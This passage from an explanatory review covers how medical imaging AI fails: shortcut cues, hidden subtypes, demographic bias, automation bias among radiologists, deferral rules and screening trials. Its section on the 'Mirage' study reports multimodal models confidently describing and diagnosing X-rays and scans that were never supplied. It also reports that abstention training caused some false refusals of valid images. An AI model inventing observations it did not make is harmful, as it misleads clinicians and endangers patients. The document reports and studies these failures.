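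Zech and colleagues also built artificial datasets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher on images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. This is better evidence than the drop in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and its true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.89.

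Researchers developed many similar programs during the pandemic. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays were accurate on images from the sources they had trained on but did poorly on images from new ones. They attributed the gap to cues such as the X-ray machine and the patient's position. Performance can also drop within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 program on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a period that ended 11 months later, and its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

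Removing a known shortcut may achieve little. Dartmouth Health describes an experiment in which networks appeared to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer, using cues such as clinic markers and differences between machines. When the researchers tried to eliminate these cues, the networks found others. Radiologists also cannot rule out a shortcut by looking at the images. According to *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, programs can predict patients' self-reported race even from scans so degraded that experts cannot recognise them as medical images.

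### How an average hides a dangerous type

Some programs use the right features and still fail on one kind of patient. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), by the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, attributes this to coarse labels. "Lung cancer", for instance, covers solid and partly solid tumours, both in the centre of the lung and at its edge. A program can do well on lung cancer overall while failing on one of these types. The study found that performance differed by up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

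Suppose that 1,000 patients have cancer, 960 of them a slow-growing type and 40 a rare, fast-growing one.

| | Slow type found (of 960) | Fast type found (of 40) | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 912 | 12 | 92.4% |
| Radiologists | 864 | 34 | 89.8% |

The program misses fewer cancers overall than the radiologists do. It misses 48 fewer slow cancers but 22 more fast ones, so it does more harm overall if missing a fast cancer is more than about 2.2 times as bad as missing a slow one. A test with 100 cancers would include about four fast ones, too few to show that the program misses more of them.

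*Hidden Stratification* measures such gaps in three ways. Researchers can label the subtypes in full before testing, search the program's errors for a pattern, or use another program to group similar images and then compare error rates between the groups. Full labelling is the most reliable method for the subtypes it covers, but researchers have to think of those subtypes beforehand.

The same problem affects groups of people. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested classifiers on three large collections of chest X-rays and a fourth combined from several sources. The classifiers consistently gave false all-clears more often to under-served patients, among whom the study counts women, Black patients and patients of low socioeconomic status.

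Newer models also have this problem. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined a model trained on images and text together. The model's rate of false all-clears differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. In general, groups with more false all-clears had fewer false alarms. This suggests that part of the gap comes from using the same cut-off for every group, which can be strict for one and lenient for another even when the model ranks patients equally well within each. Separate cut-offs could then narrow the gap, but they would not help a program that cannot recognise the fast cancer at all.

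Fairness analyses usually compare groups that hospitals record, such as age, sex and race, but work from 2026 concentrates on unrecorded groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that grouping images by a network's own internal features may not help, since training pushes networks to discard irrelevant variation such as image quality. That may be too pessimistic, because the scanner was the largest source of variation in the network's features in Badgeley's study, although that network had learned its features from photographs.

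### Findings from X-rays that nobody supplied

The most drastic test is to take the image away. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University did this in *Mirage* (2026) with multimodal models, language models that also accept images. They wrote 200 questions that presuppose an image, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to the models without one. The models included versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then judged the answers, counting an answer as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

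All the models produced mirages, on average in more than 60% of answers. A routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. GPT-5 reported clear lungs on a chest X-ray that did not exist, and Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a large stroke from a missing brain scan.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. The model reported disease more often than normal results, and heart attack and melanoma were among its common answers. The prompts falsely stated that an image was attached. A failed upload in a hospital system could likewise produce a prompt that refers to an image the model never received.

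On six standard benchmarks, four of the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. Guessing accounts for part of this. On a yes-or-no benchmark, random guessing gets 50% right, so a model that scores 80% with the images would keep 63% of its accuracy by guessing without them. But on a five-option microscopy benchmark, where guessing would get 20% right, GPT-5.1 got 44% right without the images and 61.5% with them.

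The researchers then trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the multimodal models and scored more than 10% above the radiologists on average. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions are written, and the radiologists had no comparable chance to learn them. This result discredits the benchmark as a comparison of software with radiologists, but it is weak evidence about whether the larger models use images when they have them.

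Asadi and colleagues repair benchmarks by deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed 77% of the questions in the microscopy benchmark, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell to 15.4%, which is below chance. The procedure therefore seems to overcorrect by keeping the questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The researchers warn against treating these scores as absolute, and they do not claim that the models never use images. They also found that the companies' chat interfaces produced fewer mirages than the direct connections developers use, until the prompt mentioned an attachment.

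Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate* noted in April 2026 that the paper had not yet been peer-reviewed. Hongye Zeng, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved in the work, told Live Science that new tests must check whether a model is seeing the disease or only reading the clinical context. Marcus called the paper "damning" in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*.

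Later work has looked for the cause. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that it lies in the standard training objective. Let H(A | Q, V) be the lowest average penalty a model can reach when it predicts the answer A from the question Q and the image V, and H(A | Q) the lowest it can reach from the question alone. The cost of ignoring the image is the difference between them:

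H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the wording of yes-or-no questions makes the more likely answer right 90% of the time, a model that ignores the image can reduce its average penalty to 0.33. The penalty is 0.69 for coin-flipping and 0 for reading the image perfectly, so the wording alone accounts for more than half of the possible improvement. Training sets also contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model never practices declining to answer.

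Ahmed and colleagues gave models that practice. They paired training questions with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind, and trained the models to decline in the last three cases. Across 15 versions of ten models, the mirage rate on invalid images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The training also made the models refuse some valid images. In four training runs of one model, the false refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25%, so the same method doesn't reliably produce a model that users would find usable.

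### Errors that people make and errors that software copies

Human readers tire, and they may stop searching after one abnormality and miss a second. The American X-ray studies of the 1940s found that they also disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings. Badgeley and colleagues note that when radiologists miss fractures on X-rays of the spine and limbs, it is usually because they failed to notice them rather than because they misinterpreted them. Irrelevant cues can influence people too. The Swedish radiologists who flagged so many healthy women in a test seem to have been responding to how common cancer was in it.

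An image classifier can learn to repeat people's misses, even though it doesn't tire and normally gives the same file the same score every time. Zech and colleagues used programs to extract most of their labels from radiologists' reports, so a pneumonia that the radiologist overlooked would have entered the training data as an image without pneumonia.

Only software makes the same errors at every site at once. In the example of the two cancers, a radiologist misses 15% of the fast type. If two radiologists' misses were independent, they would both miss the same cancer only about 2% of the time. The program misses 70%, and a second copy misses the same 70%, in every hospital that has installed it. However, a single correction fixes the program at every site.

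A second program from another company may not make independent errors either. All ten models that Ahmed and colleagues tested produced mirages before the extra training, as one would expect if the shared training objective caused the fault. But the invented details can differ. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, so comparing the two answers would have exposed the fabrication.

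Unfamiliar inputs are the other weakness. A classifier will score any image, even a black one that a radiologist would ask to have retaken. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) cites a study of 40 medical models whose confidence stayed high as their accuracy collapsed on degraded images. In their own experiment, Hao and Floresca took cases that Google's MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently, then blurred the images or added noise in steps until the picture was black. They identified the step at which MedGemma's rate of confident, correct answers was no higher than the accuracy of always naming the most common category. At that step, MedGemma still answered rather than abstaining in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage. Some of those answers were right. The result covers only MedGemma, because the other two models tested gave too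 few confident, correct answers to follow.

### What the available checks would miss

The main defence against shortcuts is external validation, which tests a program on images from new hospitals. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that developers often test only on images from the same source as their training set. But a new hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. If doctors at both hospitals send suspected fractures to the same kind of scanner, a program that relies on scanner type will still pass. External sets are also often too small to test performance on rare types of disease, and passing doesn't show that a program will work after later changes, such as the new machines that disrupted the mammography program's cut-offs in London.

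Lesion-level scoring gives credit only when the program marks the right place. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, an audit from June 2026, goes further by changing the image. It tests each model on 2,575 yes-or-no decisions, using the original X-ray, another patient's X-ray with the same label, the original with the abnormality covered, and the original with an irrelevant area covered. If the answer stays the same when the abnormality is covered, it probably did not depend on the abnormality. Covering an irrelevant area is the control, because a model might change its answer in response to any black patch. These methods catch right answers given for the wrong reason. They are of little use for disease spread through the whole lung, and they cannot be used for tumours that no radiologist has seen, because someone must first mark the lesion.

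Input checks are meant to block answers based on unsuitable images. In *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a model was given an unrelated image and asked about a large mass. It accepted the image as relevant and placed the mass in the pituitary gland, but the separate check blocked the answer. Withholding the 30% of answers with the lowest confidence removed more than half of the remaining mirages. Such checks catch blank images well but are bad at catching a chest X-ray from the wrong patient, because it still looks as a chest X-ray should. Most of the mirages that remained after Ahmed's training were of this kind. People also find these cases hard. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 answers about wrong images of the right type, compared with 13 of 140 about blank ones. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* points out that subtle changes in how a scanner takes images can also lower accuracy without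 setting off an alarm.

A program's confidence scores are calibrated if they match actual risk, so that about 80% of patients with a score of 80% have the disease. Calibration depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a program is calibrated at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and gives an image a score of 80%. At the NIH, where 1.2% did, the same evidence would justify a score of only about 9%. Zech and colleagues found errors on this scale. On a plot of actual risk against predicted risk, a perfectly calibrated program would have a slope of 1, but the network trained at Mount Sinai had a slope of 0.047 at the NIH, and the one trained at the NIH had a slope of 10.4 at Mount Sinai.

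Recalibrating on local patients can correct this without making the program any better at telling the sick from the healthy. A program that gave every NIH patient a score of 1.2% would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration can also hold on average and fail within groups. If a program gives 1,000 patients a score of 10% and 100 of them have cancer, it is calibrated on average, even if the rate is 5% among the 900 younger patients and 55% among the 100 older ones.

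## Experiments on experts who work with the software

Langlotz argued for keeping the radiologist on the grounds that people and software make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on this premise. To correct a program's mistakes, a radiologist has to recognise them without also overruling the program when it is right. If the program is more accurate than the radiologist, adding the radiologist could therefore make the result better or worse.

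### How researchers measure the effect

In the usual experiment, specialists read the same cases with and without the software's output. This compares each specialist with themselves, which matters because specialists differ so much in skill. Researchers leave several weeks between the two readings so that the specialists forget the cases. In *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities*, twelve physicians read 230 chest X-rays twice, four weeks apart, and their average AUC was 0.861 without the software and 0.886 with it.

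Other researchers show the software's output immediately after the reader commits to a diagnosis. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies of this kind. This order lets researchers see every change of mind, but some readers might have changed their minds on a second look even without the software.

*Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* used a weaker design. Its 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays without software and then a different 50 with it. Their average score rose from 597 to 619 and their reading time fell by about 40%, but the second set may have been easier, and the radiologists had already practised on the first.

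Physicians generally read CT scans and chest X-rays better with AI assistance than without it, according to the systematic review *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*. Some gains are too small to be sure of, as in *The virtual reference radiologist*, where accuracy rose from 75.4% to 78.3%. A hospital whose software is already more accurate than its radiologists also needs to know whether assisted radiologists do better than the software alone.

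### Radiologists with predictions and patient histories

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) makes both comparisons in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with a program's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's history, and all three together. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The program, CheXpert, uses only the X-ray and gives a probability for each possible finding.

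For each finding, the radiologists gave their own probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

The program's AUC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided ones reached 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions contained information that the program's lacked. Yet showing them the program's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the program's and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%, but the five experts had also read the histories, which may have favoured radiologists who had the same information.

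The average conceals gains and losses that cancel out. Predictions helped when the program was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when its probability was in the middle range. Extra information should never make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the error by fitting this equation to the radiologists' answers:

log-odds with the program = b × (evidence from the program) + d × (log-odds without the program)

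The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). The program's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its score is when the finding is present than when it is absent. For an ideal reasoner who also allows for any overlap between the two sources, b and d are both 1. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for b, the weight on the program's evidence, and 0.88 for d, the weight on the radiologists' own evidence, so the radiologists gave the program's evidence far less weight than their own.

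The harm arose because the radiologists treated the program's score as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. They also gave the score too little weight, but with that error alone, their judgments would still have moved in the right direction, though not far enough.

Suppose that 20% of patients have a certain finding, and a radiologist sees a shadow that the program would normally score at 70% but this time scores at 40%. The radiologist should become less confident that the finding is present, because the score is lower than such a shadow usually gets. Instead, the radiologist compares 40% with 20% and becomes more confident. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of assessments this naive reading of the score and the correct one would shift a radiologist's confidence in opposite directions, and in those cases the predictions made the radiologists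 less accurate.

The radiologists had seen fifty example cases with the program's output before they started, so the result applies to people new to the program. Longer practice with feedback might reduce both errors. Paying some of the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Which radiologists benefit

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the radiologists from the same experiment across 15 findings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the effect of the program's help on individual radiologists' average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. Their unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

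It would be hard for a hospital to give the software only to the radiologists who benefit from it, because they are hard to identify. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who gained, and weaker readers did not reliably gain more than stronger ones.

Regression to the mean may partly explain the common belief that weaker readers gain more from AI assistance. Someone who does badly on a set of cases through bad luck will probably do better on the same cases next time, with or without help. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same cases, weaker readers appeared to gain much more. When they used separate cases for each, the relationship between skill and improvement was no longer statistically significant.

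The program's errors mattered more, since inaccurate predictions made the radiologists less accurate. How well radiologists judge their own accuracy may also matter. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Martin in which those who judged it better gained more from assistance.

### Planting wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it. An accurate program makes too few mistakes for researchers to measure this bias well, so they add some deliberately. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes the experiment's design and results.

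Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
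|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the harm. As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so part of each gap may be due to correct suggestions helping them. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Still, even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, which is hard to explain without some automation bias.

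Another experiment tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. When the software wrongly cleared cancers, the radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This is a serious problem for Langlotz's argument, because his radiologist can catch 90% of the nodules that the software misses only by searching just as carefully after it gives the all-clear.

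False alarms influence people too, though perhaps not everyone. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which software had marked harmless vessels as aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as clear without the marks, but only 7 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as clear both times. The study had too few readers to show that experience reliably protects against false alarms, and the mammography results suggest that it doesn't.

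False reassurance can be harder to notice because the diagnosis may stay the same. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents sometimes changed only their confidence after seeing the software's output. They did so mainly because they trusted the software more than their first judgement, not because it had pointed out something they had overlooked.

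Dratsch told RSNA, a radiologists' society, that showing a probability with each output, explaining how the system reaches its conclusions and making users feel accountable could reduce the bias. Showing probabilities may not be enough, since the radiologists in Agarwal's study saw them and still misused them.

Radiologists gave the software too little weight in Agarwal's experiment and followed it too readily in Dratsch's. This may be because Dratsch's radiologists got a definite answer from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, while Agarwal's got a list of percentages. The two findings are also compatible, since people who give good predictions too little weight overall can still be misled by bad ones.

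### Doctors with a language model

Goh and colleagues ran two randomised trials in which doctors solved written cases with or without GPT-4. The first, published in 2024, tested 50 physicians on diagnosis. Median scores were 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The second, on managing patients, is the trial of 92 physicians whose scores were compared with o1-preview's. Doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it, but no better than GPT-4 alone.

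GPT-4 therefore helped doctors with management but made little or no difference to diagnosis, and doctors using it did not score measurably higher than the model alone in either trial. The comparison with GPT-4 alone is not entirely fair to the doctors, because the researchers wrote the prompts for that condition, and a doctor who asked a narrow question may not have seen the model's best answer.

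In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, many of them outside medicine. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to beat the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was more accurate. The average covers very different tasks and systems, so it can't predict the result for a particular clinic. It is consistent, though, with the experiments on Agarwal's radiologists and Goh's doctors.

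An example shows why it is hard for a doctor and a program together to outperform the better of the two. Suppose each gives a yes-or-no answer on 1,000 cases. Both are right on 700, only the program on 150, only the doctor on 50, and neither on 100. The program alone is right on 850 cases and the doctor alone on 750.

They disagree on 200 cases, and someone has to choose between their answers. Always choosing correctly would give the team 900 correct answers, while tossing a coin would give it 800, fewer than the program gets alone. To beat the program, the person choosing has to be right in more than 150 of the 200 cases, or 75%. A team can therefore outperform both members only if their errors differ and someone can tell, often enough, which of them is right. The formula that reached an AUC of 0.88 shows that Agarwal's radiologists and the AI did make different errors, but the radiologists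 did not recognize often enough which answer was right.

### Who has the last word on a mammogram

In the AIMS programme, Google's software found more cancers than the first human reader on stored mammograms. The programme also included a large test of the second condition. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared two forms of double reading for 45,602 women screened at two London centres. One used the original decisions of both human readers, and the other kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader with the software.

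One centre sends only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sends every case that either reader wants to recall. Under these rules, the two forms of double reading produced 8,732 arbitrations. Twenty-two accredited readers settled them in pairs, and their decisions did not affect anyone's care. They saw the current mammogram, any earlier one, the first reader's opinion, and either the second reader's opinion or boxes marking the areas the software flagged as suspicious. The software did not display its scores. Only one of the 22 had worked with AI before, but all had training that included 100 example cases.

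Within 39 months of the screen, 723 of the women had a cancer diagnosis.

| | Two human readers | Human reader and program |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged by either reader | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women cleared by both readers | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Healthy women cleared after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |

After arbitration, the form with the program was non-inferior on both sensitivity and specificity. The study allowed a generous drop of five percentage points, but a much stricter margin would have given the same result. The data are consistent with a drop in sensitivity of at most 0.7 points and no drop in specificity.

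The program also halved the number of ordinary human readings. The reduction is 46% after allowing for the 8.7% of women whose images it could not process, such as those with implants. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that had sent only disagreements and by 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. Kelly and colleagues took that ratio from earlier work, in which an arbitration reading averaged 132 seconds and an ordinary one 25.

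But the program's advantage in finding cancer almost disappeared in arbitration. Based on the percentages in the table, the human reader and the program together had flagged about 70 more cancers than the two human readers. After arbitration, the difference was about nine. The panels had overruled the program on 93 women who did have cancer. Screening had originally found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round.

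The panels also removed 2,307 of the program's 3,124 false alarms (74%), so they were not simply careless. The tumour's location was on record for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of them, the program had marked the wrong place, and the panel was right to reject those marks. The program had marked only the cancer in 24 women, the cancer along with other areas in 20, and one cancer but not another in four.

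Earlier mammograms may explain some of the rejections. About three-quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the program as second reader. A panel that saw no change since the last screen may have dismissed the program's mark because the panel knew the program uses only current images. Twelve of the 21 readers who answered a survey said the program was unreliable when earlier images existed, and most of the 21 trusted it only "somewhat".

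Experts may come to trust the software more as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) found that radiologists in one hospital system at first rejected 30% of the lung clots their software flagged, but only 12% by the second year. Greater trust would catch some of the 93 cancers, but it would also let through some of the false alarms that the panels removed.

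### How likely a cancer has to be

Whether the panels decided well depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless recall. Let p be the probability that a woman has cancer, c(FP) the cost of a needless recall and c(FN) the cost of a miss. Clearing her has an average cost of p × c(FN), and recalling her has an average cost of (1 − p) × c(FP). Recalling her is therefore the better choice when

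p > c(FP) / (c(FP) + c(FN))

Agarwal and colleagues express the same rule as odds. From their radiologists' decisions, they estimate that the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold at a probability of one in three. That figure applies to findings on chest X-rays, and most people would presumably set it much lower for cancer screening.

Suppose, for illustration, that a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall. The threshold for recall is then a 1/51 chance of cancer, or about 2%. If a panel clears 1,000 women who each have a 5% chance of cancer, it is right about 95% of the time, but it misses about 50 cancers, which are as bad as 2,500 needless recalls. Recalling all 1,000 would have been the better decision, because it would have caused only about 950 needless recalls.

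The AIMS panels were closer to the threshold. They overruled the program on 2,400 women, of whom 93 (3.9%) had cancer. At 50 to 1, recalling all of these women would have been better than clearing them all if further tests had found every cancer. But those tests might well have missed some, because the program often marked the wrong place. If we count only the 48 women with at least one correctly marked cancer, the rate is 2.0%, almost exactly the threshold.

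If a miss is only 20 times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold is 4.8%, and the panels were right to clear these women as a group. The lower ratio may be right for some of the cancers found at the next screen, since finding a slow-growing tumour three years later may do little harm.

The panels could have done better by recalling only those of the 2,400 women who were most likely to have cancer, but the program gave them little help in identifying them. Its boxes did not show whether a score was just above the cut-off or far above it. Warren and colleagues suggest displaying a confidence value for each box and letting the program use earlier images.

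Instructions to the panel can also lower the threshold for recall. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, known as the GEMINI study, senior readers reviewed the cases of women whom only the program had flagged for recall. The researchers told the readers to recall women with subtle changes that might point to cancer, as well as those with clearly suspicious ones.

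### Dividing the cases instead

With deferral, the software and the specialist judge different cases. The software decides those in which its score is very low or very high, and the specialist reads the rest without seeing its output. The specialist therefore cannot adopt the software's answer or misread its score.

Leibig and colleagues simulated such a rule in 2022 with mammograms from the German screening programme. They reported that their software was less accurate than the average radiologist when it was used on every case. When it was used only on the cases it classified with high confidence, about 63% of them, and the radiologist read the rest, sensitivity rose by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 compared with the radiologist alone. A program can therefore be useful for part of the work even if it is less accurate than the specialist overall.

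CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, uses past cases to learn at which scores to rely on a diagnostic program and at which to rely on the clinician. For each past case, it needs the program's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. It then estimates, for each range of scores, which of the two is more likely to be right. On British mammograms, the researchers reported 25% fewer false alarms than double reading with arbitration, with no more missed cancers.

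Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out the best rule for assigning each case, based on the program's score, to the program alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with the program's predictions. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. For airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), the rule involved radiologists in at most 51% of cases, however serious they assumed a miss to be. In most of those cases, the radiologist worked without the predictions. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, the rule would show them the predictions far more often, so the argument for having radiologists work without predictions depends on errors that training might correct.

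All three results were calculated from past readings, assuming that specialists would read the remaining cases as they did before, which may not be true. Suppose that 70 of 10,000 women have cancer and the software clears 6,000 women, three of whom have it. The radiologists are left with 67 cancers among 4,000 women, so cancer is more than twice as common in the images they read. They might then flag more women, as the Swedish radiologists in the test by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues seem to have done. They might also lose some skill if they no longer saw the easy cases.

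A deferral rule also depends on the software's confidence being justified. If the software gives a rare, fast-growing cancer a very low score, no specialist will look at the image. In AIMS, the panels could at least reject a false alarm. Under full deferral, nobody reviews the cases the software decides, so a programme would need to check a random sample of them to learn what the software was missing.

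## Trials in live screening and care

Researchers have tested deferral rules only in simulations, and nobody acted on the AIMS panels' decisions. In a live study, doctors examine and treat women based on what the radiologists and the software find.

### What random assignment adds

A screening centre that installs software and compares its results with the previous year's cannot be sure the software caused any difference. The women, the machines and the radiologists' habits may also have changed, as they did at the London services in AIMS. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which women get the new procedure. With 50,000 women in each group, the groups will be almost identical in age, breast density and even factors that nobody recorded. If their results then differ by more than chance would explain, the procedure is the cause.

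Random assignment also lets researchers compare what happens to the women later. In a paired study, by contrast, radiologists and software both read every woman's images, and doctors treat any cancer that either finds. Such a study can compare the cancers found precisely, because both readings cover the same women. It cannot show how many interval cancers each procedure would have left, because every woman was screened with both.

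### Why finding more cancers may not help

Suppose a new procedure finds 14 more cancers in every 10,000 women. Some of these would have caused symptoms before the next screen, and finding them early may save lives. The next screen would have caught others, often with little harm from the delay. The rest would never have caused symptoms. Gunsoy, Garcia-Closas and Moss (2012), in *Modelling the overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography screening*, call these overdiagnosis, meaning cancers found by screening that would not otherwise have come to light in the woman's lifetime.

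In overdiagnosis, unlike a false alarm, the tumour is real and a biopsy confirms it, but it would never have caused harm. No test can tell which tumours are harmless, so doctors treat them all. Whitaker (2025), in *AI in breast cancer screening may do more harm than good*, estimates that screening 1,000 women for ten years prevents one death from breast cancer and leads to three women being overdiagnosed. He argues that better treatment has since shrunk the benefit, that screening now does net harm, and that software which finds more cancers could add to that harm. His view of screening itself is contested, and the NHS still estimates that its programme prevents about 1,300 deaths a year. But his point about software holds even if screening is worthwhile, because a harmless tumour counts as a success in the detection rate.

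The interval cancer rate is a better test because a tumour that never causes symptoms will not become an interval cancer, so finding it cannot lower the rate. But interval cancers are rare, and better reading can prevent only some of them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and could see signs of cancer in only 31%. Software could therefore prevent at most about a third of such cancers, unless it can detect what radiologists cannot see even in hindsight.

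### MASAI

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in a mammography screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and later excluded 19 of them from the analysis.

A program called Transpara gave each examination in the software group a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. At that rate, 100 examinations need 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction. The researchers reported a 44% reduction in reading workload, so they probably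 counted readings rather than hours.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the trial's results, which came out in three stages. Among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without, a difference that chance could just about explain. In the full trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, a 29% increase with the software that is unlikely to be due to chance. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the outcome the trial was designed to measure, interval cancers.

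| | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so MASAI did not test software working alone. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the marks. Lång told AuntMinnie that her team is now running the program on the control group's images and studying how it influences radiologists (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*).

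### Why 12% fewer is not an established reduction

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers in the trial, 82 compared with 93. The count is correct, but it alone does not show that the software caused the difference.

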